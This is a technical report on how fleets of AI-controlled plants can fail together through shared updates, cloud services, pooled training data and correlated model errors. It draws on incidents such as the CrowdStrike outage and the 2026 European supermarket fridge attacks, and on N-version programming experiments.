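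The three groups produce a lower peak for the same average delay of two hours. However, 23 MW of demand still appears in one second at midnight, whereas with random starts demand builds up over two hours. A small random delay within each group would make that jump more gradual.

Random delays do not stagger the sites' responses if every copy of the policy picks the same delay. This can happen because computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. Giving each site a different seed, based on its serial number for instance, avoids this.

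A building that postpones cooling has to catch up later. If 1,000 buildings each have a 100 kW chiller that runs half the time, their average demand is 50 MW. In this example, each building warms by 2°C an hour with its chiller off and cools by 2°C an hour with it on. If a price signal switches all the chillers off for an hour, demand falls to zero. Every chiller then runs continuously for an hour to remove the extra heat, and demand reaches 100 MW, twice its usual level. The rebound in real buildings would be somewhat smaller, because heat enters more slowly as the rooms warm up.

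Spreading the recovery randomly over three hours would lower that peak to about 67 MW. At any time, at most a third of the buildings would be catching up, while the rest ran their chillers half the time as usual. But some buildings would stay 2°C too warm for up to three more hours. A data centre may not be able to tolerate that, and would then need stored cold water or a smaller initial reduction in cooling.

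Timing can also matter in ordinary operation. The Google and Trane cooling systems described earlier issue new settings every five minutes. If 100 sites did this at the same moment, their changes in demand would coincide. Starting each site's cycle three seconds after the previous site's would spread the changes over the full five minutes at almost no cost.

Central coordination can do better than chance, but it adds another system that all the plants depend on. In *Organising AI for safety*, a desk study, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals to use AI in microgrids, small local grids that can separate from the main one. Most of the research they reviewed is still in development. They warn that if a central energy manager fails, the whole microgrid can fail with it. Local controllers avoid that risk but need reliable communication to stay coordinated.

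Gazos and colleagues also identify demand forecasts as a weak point, because several other functions rely on them. Random delays would not correct a bad forecast that every site shared. If the forecast predicted a mild evening and the evening turned out hot, all the sites might empty their batteries too early.

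## Software updates, cloud services and remote access as shared causes

Sites with separate policies can still act on the same bad demand forecast if they all download it from one source. Software updates, cloud services and remote access connect sites in a similar way. Updates install new code or weights, cloud services compute actions off site, and remote logins let technicians change settings without a visit. Two data centres with different cooling models could fail on the same night if both models run in one cloud, or if an intruder obtains the login of a contractor who maintains both sites.

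Most of the evidence on these channels comes from conventional software in office computers, cloud services and supermarket fridges. The exception is a study of robots that share a learned policy.

### Updates that crash machines or hide a defect

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. Its Falcon software watches for attacks from inside the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Falcon recognises new kinds of attack by reading small files of detection rules, which CrowdStrike sends out frequently.

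The underlying mistake was about five months old. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, a version of Falcon released in February allowed a certain type of rule to use 21 inputs, while another part of the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the July rules needed that input, so Falcon read past the end of the list into memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it also expected 21 inputs.

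CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many were at airlines, hospitals and banks. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not updates to the rule files. A fleet of AI-controlled plants could have the same gap if its operator tested new weights carefully but deployed smaller files without the same testing, such as the one that translates sensor names in Amazon's cooling system.

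Recovery was slow because many machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file. A single correction can fix a whole fleet quickly only if the machines can still receive it. Staff often had to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand, and machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, 20 technicians would need more than 60 working hours to repair 5,000 machines. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July that about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

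Other updates work for months before they fail. In November 2026, a worldwide outage interrupted Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services. Microsoft linked it to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*. The failure came during a later server upgrade. Microsoft said that the defect overwhelmed servers "under certain load conditions", as the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports, and that AI agents had not caused the outage.

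A latent defect of this kind is much like a policy's failure region. Suppose a new cooling policy fails only under an unusual combination of heat and load, which occurs on about one day in 200. The chance of such a day within two weeks of the update is about 7 percent, and it reaches 90 percent only after 15 months. By then, every site would probably have the update, even if the operator had started with a few. Watching ten sites instead of one doesn't shorten the wait if they all have the same weather and load. The wait also depends on the season, since the first heatwave after an October update may not come until the following summer.

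### Hosted services

If a cloud service computes the actions, a change to that service can affect every site without anyone installing anything locally. In October 2025, for example, a faulty configuration caused an outage when it spread through Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which routes internet traffic to many applications. A software defect had let the configuration past Microsoft's checks. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Microsoft blocked further changes, then restored the last known working configuration in phases.

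A hosted service can still be more reliable than a computer at each site. Suppose 100 sites each have their own computer, which is down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A cloud service might be down only 0.1 percent of the time, or about 9 hours a year, so moving to it would cut total downtime by four fifths. But all 100 sites would lose their policy at once for those 9 hours, whereas with separate computers, more than five sites would be down at the same time for only a few minutes a year.

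The harm depends on what each plant does without the service. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska (2026), reports that coordinated attacks in December 2025 caused 30 wind and solar installations to lose contact with the grid operator, but they continued to generate electricity. A cooling system whose local controls can run without the cloud would similarly keep its servers cool, though less efficiently.

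A wrong answer from a hosted service can do more damage than no answer. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that shared a learned policy, which ran on cloud servers at the other end of a single network link. If a robot's control program crashed and restarted, an action computed for the robot's old position could arrive late and still be carried out. Neither the robot nor the cloud would have registered an error. The system therefore labels every request and discards any reply meant for an earlier session. A cloud service could similarly swap the replies for two data centres, so that each received a plausible command meant for the other.

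### Learning from pooled experience

The same 96 robots also show how sites can share a fault through their training data. They did tasks such as packing a phone and its accessories into a box, and an operator labelled each attempt a success or a failure.

Successful attempts went into a shared store, and the policy learned to imitate the actions in them. The policy never imitated failures, but the system used them to choose which stored moments to train it on more often. The system took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before each failure and searched the store for the most similar moments, typically choosing ten. The updated policy went back to all the robots, whose next attempts supplied new data.

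Pooling data from 96 robots raised the success rate at packing phones from 79 to 98 percent, measured on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. With 16 robots the rate rose only to 87 percent, and with eight, pooling made the policy worse.

If one operator labelled failed attempts as successes, the policy would learn to imitate them, and every robot would receive the updated policy. The search could make this worse, because a mislabelled failure probably resembles other failures more closely than a real success does, so the system would choose it often. In a fleet of 96, one robot supplies about 1 percent of the data. If the system trained on that robot's data ten times as often as on data from the others, that data would make up nearly 10 percent of the training.

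The system handled breakdowns much more easily than it would handle bad labels. A fault interrupted some robot every 22 minutes on average, but these interruptions took up only 1.3 percent of total robot time because the other robots kept working while one restarted. A wrong label wouldn't stop any robot, so the operators would have no immediate reason to look for it.

In a fleet of data centres, the bad data would more likely come from an instrument. Suppose ten sites pool their records to train one model of how their rooms heat up, and a sensor at one site reads 3°C too low. In ordinary weather, a model that averages all ten sites' records is wrong by about 0.3°C. But if only the site with the bad sensor has recorded a 40°C day, the model could be wrong by the full 3°C on such days at every site. Pooling helps most in rare conditions because few sites have records of them, but this also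 makes one site's mistake hardest to notice.

Using different models would not remove this link if they were all trained on the same pool of records. Training each site's model only on that site's records would remove it, but the model would then learn nothing from a heatwave elsewhere.

### The attacks on supermarket fridges

Supermarkets connect their fridges to the internet partly because European rules require time-stamped temperature records and an alarm, as Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains. The connection also allows remote maintenance. In October and November 2026, attackers used such connections to spoil food across Europe.

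The first wave began in France on the night of 11 October. Attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers and set off long defrost cycles, which warmed the units (The Irish Times, *Supervalu removes frozen and chilled food from shelves at 13 stores*, 2026). They timed the heating for between 11 pm and 4 am, when few staff were present (Ynetnews, *Supermarket cyberattacks spread across Europe as hackers turn freezers into ovens*). The attack hit about 700 grocery stores and caused at least 15 fires, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). An official French report put the food losses in the tens of millions of euros (TechRadar, *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*, 2026).

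French authorities blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found compromised controllers in Danfoss's AK-SM and AK-SC series and in the xweb ranges sold under the Copeland and Dixell names, according to Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026). Dixell belongs to Copeland, so the affected products come from two manufacturers. A chain that split its purchases between them would have had little protection if both companies' controllers were open to the internet.

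A second wave, on the night of 1 November, hit businesses in at least 11 European countries. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists nine of them: Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. Attackers set some Swedish freezers to 50°C. In Ireland, SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores, and SuperValu's owner said the incident affected only one model of refrigerator. Temperatures also rose at three sites of France's national blood service, but staff noticed and corrected the problem quickly.

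Most stores in the affected chains were not hit. The figures below come from company statements in TechCentral.ie and The Pulse of NH's *European grocery chains’ freezers, refrigerators targeted in apparent cyberattacks*, except ICA's size, which comes from IBTimes UK's *Hackers Remotely Set Swedish Supermarket Freezers to 50C in Devastating Overnight Cyberattack* (2026).

| Chain | Stores affected in November | Stores in the chain | Share |
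|---|---|---|---|
| ICA, Sweden | 23 | about 1,300 | 1.8% |
| Coop, Sweden | 7 | more than 800 | under 0.9% |
| Carrefour, Belgium | 15 | 700 | 2.1% |
| Kesko, Finland | "only a handful" | 1,100 | under 1% |

Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the supermarket fridge hack "wasn't an AI attack", according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*.

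The head of the UK centre said that the French fridges were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. According to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the French Senate that the attackers had exploited basic weaknesses like these, not the flaws that researchers had already documented in Danfoss equipment. If so, installing the updates for those flaws would not have been enough to prevent the October attack.

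These weaknesses had lain dormant, like most of the hardware faults in the nuclear records. Chance would rarely expose such faults at several sites on the same day, but an attacker can exploit them everywhere at once and at the most harmful time.

Other countries had three weeks' warning before the second wave, but many didn't have time to act on it. Coop had planned a system upgrade because of the French attack, but the second wave came before the upgrade. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel had moved most of its customers to a secure connection, but its chief executive said a full fix also required physical changes to the units, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026).

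### Why ICA's affected stores were outside its network

ICA said that all 23 of its affected stores had connected their refrigeration equipment outside its centrally managed network. Eight of them had to throw food away. This is some of the best evidence from the attacks on how a site's connections affect its risk, but it is easy to overinterpret.

ICA did not state how many of its stores have equipment outside the central network. If half do, and the attack struck 23 stores independently and at random, the chance that all 23 would come from that half is less than 1 in 8 million. That would be strong evidence that the central network protected the rest, but only if the 23 stores are independent, and they may not be. ICA said that an external provider had supplied the control systems involved. If all 23 stores used one contractor with one kind of remote access, they amount to a single observation,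 and the chance that it would fall in the outside half is one in two.

The stores outside the network may also have had different equipment. A shop that arranges its own connection may choose its own fridges and keep them longer. If so, old controllers could explain the result just as well as the network does.

Other chains reported a similar pattern. Kesko's affected stores also ran their refrigeration outside its central security network, according to Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*. In Belgium, the owner of the Spar stores said that independent shopkeepers ran the five affected stores and had their own refrigeration systems. Similar reports from three companies make chance a less likely explanation, but the same difference in equipment could explain all three cases.

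A stronger test would compare stores with the same controller model inside and outside the network. That comparison would still leave out the risk from the central network. An attacker or a bad update that got into ICA's network might reach far more than 23 stores, and a night when nobody got in doesn't show how likely that is.

### Official advice

On 5 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four other federal agencies told operators to take refrigeration controls off the public internet. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* reports that they also advised operators to separate these controls from business networks, change default passwords, require two-factor authentication, replace unsupported equipment and limit which devices can make changes. They recommended safe operating limits too, with alerts when a unit exceeds them. A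 limit on temperature settings would have blocked an instruction to heat a freezer to 50°C. It might not have stopped the defrost attacks, because freezers need to defrost regularly. Operators would also have to limit how long a defrost cycle can last.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review all remotely accessible refrigeration equipment, whoever made it, and to check temperature settings, defrost schedules and alarms for unauthorised changes. Sweden's response team, CERT-SE, passed on EU advice to install security updates promptly (*EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem*, 2026).

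Many owners acted quickly. By 5 November, the number of affected Danfoss and Copeland controllers visible on the internet had fallen by 53 percent, according to figures from the research company Censys in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026). The UK also had thousands of controllers made by Resource Data Management taken off the open internet, according to UA.News' *UK protects thousands of refrigerators from hackers*. Some shops unplugged the cables and had staff check temperatures by hand. Resource Data Management denied that the weakness was critical and had found no sign of an attack on its controllers.

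Installing security updates promptly also increases the risk of a shared failure like CrowdStrike's. During the outages of November 2026, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked a failure at the National Security Agency to urgent patches for the programming language PHP that had left some systems unable to restart as expected. But delaying updates is dangerous too. Google warned the same week that attackers were using AI to study new updates, identify the flaw each one fixed and build attacks on machines that had not yet installed the update.

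The operator of an AI-controlled fleet may need to install a security fix at every site within days, while new weights for a policy that already works can usually wait for months of testing. The operator can follow both schedules only if the supplier delivers the fix and the weights separately. If they come in one package, the operator must either install the new weights before testing them fully or leave the security flaw open during the tests.

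## Whether running different models makes failures independent

An operator can limit the effects of a faulty policy by running different models at different sites, so that a fault in one leaves the others working, or by running several models at one site to check one another's commands. Both uses rely on the models failing at different times. The evidence on whether they do comes from conventional programs, language models and simulated robots, not real plants.

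### Four models across 100 sites

Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that stops every site running it. If all 100 sites in a fleet run one model, the whole fleet stops about once a century. If four models run 25 sites each, one fault stops only 25 sites, but faults are about four times as frequent because any of the four models can fail. In both cases, the average loss is one site a year.

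Each model also gathers only a quarter of the experience. If a certain valve sticks once in 50 years at each site, the problem will first appear after six months on average in a fleet of 100 sites, and after two years in a group of 25. When the robots described earlier pooled data from 16 machines instead of 96, their policy failed at packing a phone about six times as often. A mature policy probably gains less from extra data, so the last column below is a pessimistic case. It assumes that a quarter of the experience makes each model four times as likely to fail.

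| | One model | Four models, equally reliable | Four models, each four times as likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any fault in a year | 1% | 3.9% | 15% |
| Average number of sites stopped per year | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that 50 or more stop | 1% | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| Chance that all 100 stop | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 390,000 |

In the pessimistic case, running four models barely reduces the chance of losing half the fleet. Even when the models are equally reliable, running four doesn't help every customer. A customer who needs 80 working sites is worse off, because the fleet drops to 75 or fewer in 3.9 percent of years, compared with 1 percent under a single model. A customer who needs 60 is much better off with four models.

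The tiny chances in the bottom row are correct only if the models fail independently. If the four models are equally reliable and a tenth of each one's faults also affect the other three, the chance of losing all 100 sites rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000.

### Models that check one another at one site

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that compare the outputs of two programs and respond when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two separate programs control the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red if two programs disagree.

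If two programs disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is right, so the system needs a safe way to respond to disagreements. A train can stop at a red signal, but a data centre can't simply stop its cooling and would have to switch to a fallback controller. With three programs, a majority can outvote one that is wrong.

Voting works less well for control settings than for yes-or-no decisions. One policy might run three chillers hard while another runs four gently, and both could be right. A voter that alternated between them would keep starting and stopping the fourth chiller. Taking the middle of three values works for a single setting, such as a water temperature. But a policy like the one Trane tested issues 12 settings at once, and choosing the middle value of each could produce a combination that none of the policies proposed.

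A comparison also misses any mistake the models share. In the heatwave example, if three policies each chose three chillers, they would agree and the site would still overheat. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns of the same problem in groups of AI agents, which can agree because they share a weakness.

Two policies with the same weakness may fail on different days if they run at different sites, because the sites usually have different weather and loads. Models that check one another lack this advantage. The experiments below mostly gave every version identical inputs, so they resemble the case of several models running at one site, or at sites in the same heatwave.

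### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If the versions fail independently, a few ordinary programs can make one very reliable system. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine.

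The students wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which uses radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

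Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 17. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three failed on about 40, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, a group of three would have failed on only one or two inputs in a million, a reduction by a factor of nearly 500.

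### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They called the work of the experiment's student programmers a "casual programming process" and considered 200 acceptance tests too few. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a stricter process that sets explicit requirements for diversity, isolates the teams from each other and has rules for communication.

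Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 tests. They also pointed out that these programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. That comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six versions of a program, written in six languages. Programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But nobody had tested whether the versions failed on the same inputs, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's programs, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code often did.

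Knight and Leveson and their critics also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which most versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. The critics argued that only matching errors would cause a voter to select a wrong answer. For an AI-controlled plant, the better definition depends on what happens when the models' outputs differ. Different wrong answers do little harm if the plant switches to a fallback controller that can keep it running, but they are as bad as matching ones if it has no fallback.

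A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities also found that failures were not independent, although its development process was close to the one the critics favoured. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.6 percent to 0.02 percent, only about twice the rate that independence would give. The amount of overlap in failures can therefore vary widely between projects.

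The critics had no controlled experiment showing that a stricter process would leave fewer shared faults, though they may have been right. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably not reduce correlated failures much.

### Why separately built versions fail together

In 1985, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation of why separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never speak to each other still tend to make mistakes on the hard ones.

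Let h(x) be the chance that a newly built version fails on input x. A version's overall failure rate, p, is the average of h over all inputs. If two teams work independently, both versions fail on input x with probability h(x)². As with sites that share conditions, averaging gives the overall chance that both fail:

E[h²] = p² + Var(h).

When separate teams write programs for the same task, h is the probability that a program fails on a given input, and p is the average of h over all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on a random input with probability p². The actual probability is p² plus the variance of h, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Isolating the teams from each other doesn't remove this correlation, because it comes from some inputs being harder than others.

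Suppose each newly trained cooling policy has a 30 percent chance of acting wrongly on the hottest 1 percent of days and a 0.1 percent chance on any other day. Its overall failure rate is about 0.4 percent. Two separately built policies would both fail on about 9 days in 10,000, 57 times as often as if their failures were independent. Four would all fail on about 8 days in 100,000, compared with 1 day in 4 billion under independence.

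A vote among three such policies would fail on 0.22 percent of days, slightly more than half the rate for a single policy. If the failures were independent, the vote would fail on 0.005 percent of days. On days so hard that each policy is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes failure more likely. For example, if each policy has a 70 percent chance of error, a majority of three is wrong 78 percent of the time.

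Eckhardt and Lee's result is also too optimistic for many learned policies, because it assumes the versions share only the problem. If all the suppliers train in a simulator that leaves out hot exhaust on the roof, their policies will fail together more often than difficult weather alone would cause.

### Forcing the methods apart

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods. If method A fails on input x with probability a(x) and method B with probability b(x), the chance that both fail is

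E[ab] = p_A p_B + Cov(a, b),

where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two versions can therefore do better than independence, which is impossible in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Suppose policy A learned from past data and is more likely to fail in record heat, while policy B uses a physical model that omits recirculating exhaust and is more likely to fail on still days. Each policy's problem weather occurs on 1 percent of days. Each has a 30 percent chance of failing on those days and a 0.1 percent chance on other days.

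| Pair of policies | Days per million on which both fail |
|---|---|
| Both built by the same method | 901 |
| Different methods, half of the hard days in common | 454 |
| Independent failures | 16 |
| Different methods, no hard days in common | 7 |

The second row is probably more realistic than the last, since heatwaves often bring still air. Even so, using different methods halves the number of joint failures.

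Littlewood and Miller's model also gives a general reason to mix methods. Suppose a and b are the probabilities that versions built by methods A and B fail on a given input. Because the average of (a − b)² over all inputs cannot be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If the two same-method pairs are equally reliable, a mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. But if B is much worse than A, two versions of A may be the better choice.

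### Programs written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. It used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

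Most of these failures came from the same geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did this by computing the circle through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

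Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and any two reasonable programs could outvote it. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so voting was much better at removing an outlier than at correcting the shared mistake.

Some of the other shared errors came from an ambiguity in the specification. Buyers of plant controllers could also cause shared errors through their specifications. If the contracts with four suppliers all gave the wrong maximum heat load, the suppliers would build four policies with the same gap.

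Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 language models on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems in five languages and three styles of instruction. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement.

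Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. The overlap also grew on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest permitted values. This is a problem for fleet operators, who would want a second model mainly for unusual conditions. But most of the 12 models are well behind current models, so the exact percentages may have changed.

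### Language models that answer questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard (71 models), compared with 33 percent by chance, and 42 percent of the time on the second (349 models), compared with 13 percent by chance. Errors were also correlated in a smaller test in which 20 models rated job applicants.

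Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but accurate models also agreed more often when they shared neither. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

These figures describe whether two models agree when both are wrong, but don't measure how often both are wrong. Agreement matters for models that vote at one site, because a shared wrong answer can win the vote. It matters less for models at different sites, since two sites that overheat are both out of service even if the causes differ.

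*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same question. Its first version, from June, reported that this happened on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics questions. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help when all of them are wrong.

The author withdrew that figure in September. According to the correction, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), all 17 questions that every model had seemed to fail were evaluation errors. In 16 cases the marking was at fault, for instance because no response could match the reference answer, and in the other a response had been cut short. After the correction, there were no questions among the 330 that every model failed. A check of hard science questions also found none, and a broader test found one in 124, which reviewers considered ambiguous.

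The corrected result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a fleet with four models. In a pool of 67, at least one model is nearly always right, whereas four models are more likely to all be wrong. The mathematics test was also easy for current models, and the best scored 98.8 percent. Even with no shared failures in 330 questions, the true rate of shared failures could be as high as about 1 percent.

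*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, but some of those questions were flawed. An operator that tested its policies in a faulty simulator could likewise conclude that they shared a weakness when the simulator was wrong. A simulator that leaves out a real hazard is more dangerous, because it would make all the policies look safe.

Models' errors in numerical forecasts are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the probabilities that three models from different companies gave for 568 future events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, rather than the 67 percent that independent errors would allow. Adding more models soon stops helping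 because some questions are hard for all of them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also concludes that more models cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from such questions.

### Robots and numerical predictions

A robot benchmark from October 2026 separates the effect of hard tasks from other causes of shared failure. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated two-armed robot 26 household, shop and factory tasks. The language model GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot and could hand control to a policy trained for such tasks. They ran the same 510 trials with each of two trained policies.

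The robot failed 241 trials with one policy and 226 with the other. Both policies failed in 164 trials, compared with about 107 expected if the failures were independent. Most of the difference came from some tasks being much harder than others. When Yao and colleagues assumed independence only within each task, they expected 168 shared failures. On the four tasks that required the most precise movements, both policies failed in 65 of 80 trials.

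This fits the pattern in Littlewood and Miller's formula, with a positive covariance between the two set-ups across tasks. Once the difficulty of each task is known, a failure with one policy gives almost no further information about the other. But both set-ups used the same language model as the controller, so some tasks may have been hard because of its weaknesses. Other tasks might have been hard for a completely different controller.

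Only 58 of the 164 shared failures had the same kind of decisive incident in both runs, so an operator that compared only the symptoms would underestimate the overlap. Knight and Leveson's programs similarly had overlapping failures caused by faults that looked unrelated.

The benchmark also shows that a controller doesn't automatically use the stronger of two methods. The language model left about two thirds of the robot's movement to the trained policy, whether or not that policy was good at the task. With one of the policies, the robot completed 56 percent of the tasks. It would have completed 61 percent if each task had been given to whichever of the two was better at it, chosen in hindsight.

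In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), from the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, studied simpler models, some of them closer to those that predict a building's energy use. They trained several kinds on the same Californian house prices. The errors of every pair were positively correlated, and three models of different types had correlations above 0.7. In a separate test with images, networks designed for image recognition made errors only weakly related to those of other types, so the choice of method can affect how correlated the errors are.

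Eight models of one type, each trained without one of the original inputs, still made moderately to strongly correlated errors because the remaining inputs contained much of the same information. Removing one temperature sensor from a second cooling policy's inputs would probably also do little to make its errors independent of the first policy's if three other sensors measured nearly the same thing.

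### What these results can show about plant controllers

The percentages from language models should not go into a plant's reliability calculation. Those models learn from much of the same public text, while many refinery and building policies learn mostly from one plant's records. The policies' errors could overlap less than those of language models, or more if several suppliers use the same records or simulator.

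A plant can also tolerate some mistakes. A cooling policy that runs too few chillers for five minutes can correct itself before the room overheats, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics question stays wrong. The mistakes that matter are those that persist, such as running too few chillers throughout a long heatwave.

The same mechanism applies to control policies. Extreme weather is hard for any policy without experience of it, and a bad sensor reading is hard for any policy that depends on the sensor. The building studies described earlier also support this, since separate policies trained by one method all did badly in the same season, while models built by different methods had errors of very different sizes.

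The results for AI-written programs apply more directly, because two suppliers may use similar coding agents to write the software that cleans sensor data. Both programs could then contain the same mistake, even if the policies have nothing in common.

An operator can measure how much two policies' failures overlap by running both on the same stored or simulated conditions. Nogueira and colleagues' formula for the number of shared failures expected by chance is F₁F₂/T, where F₁ and F₂ are the policies' failure counts and T is the number of tests. If each policy fails on 100 of 10,000 hours, about one shared failure would be expected by chance, and 30 would be a clear sign that the failures are correlated.

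Much of that overlap might disappear if the operator compared only hours with similar weather, as happened within each task on the robot benchmark. But the total overlap matters more for a fleet in one region, because the same weather reaches many of its sites at once. Past records often lack the most dangerous conditions, so the tests also need simulated ones, ideally from a simulator that neither supplier used for training.

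### The kinds of diversity in nuclear guidance

Nuclear engineers have classified the ways two control systems can differ. NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, functional, human, signal and software. NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, splits equipment diversity into two kinds, and renames human diversity as life-cycle diversity and software diversity as logic diversity. Both reports address conventional controls, so the last column below is an interpretation.

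| Kind of diversity | Example in a reactor | Nearest counterpart for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital controls | A learned policy and a physics-based controller |
| Equipment manufacturer | Two suppliers | Two AI suppliers |
| Logic processing equipment | Two types of processor | Two types of chip |
| Function | Control rods and injected boron | Running more chillers and reducing the computing load |
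| Life-cycle | Separate design and test teams | Separate teams, training data, simulators and tests |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron measurements | Policies that rely on different sensors |
| Logic | Different algorithms | Different networks, training methods or objectives |

Different chips are the least useful of these against a faulty policy. They protect against a hardware defect, but a policy that runs three chillers at 42°C will do so on almost any chip. A second supplier helps only to the extent that the rest of its work differs from the first supplier's, and both may use the same base model or cloud service.

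Signal and functional diversity are more promising because they change which conditions are hard for a policy to handle. A policy that measures the temperature at the servers could notice overheating that a policy relying on the outdoor reading would miss. Reducing the computing load lowers the heat even if every policy has misjudged the chillers. A separate safety layer with no AI would be the widest design difference.

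Neither list has its own category for training data or for the objective, the formula that scores a policy during training. Engineers write down the requirements for conventional software, and reviewers can check them. A learned policy gets much of its behaviour from its data and objective, so two networks with different architectures may be less diverse than two with the same architecture trained on different data. An operator that adapted the nuclear categories would need to add training data and the objective, and ask suppliers about them.

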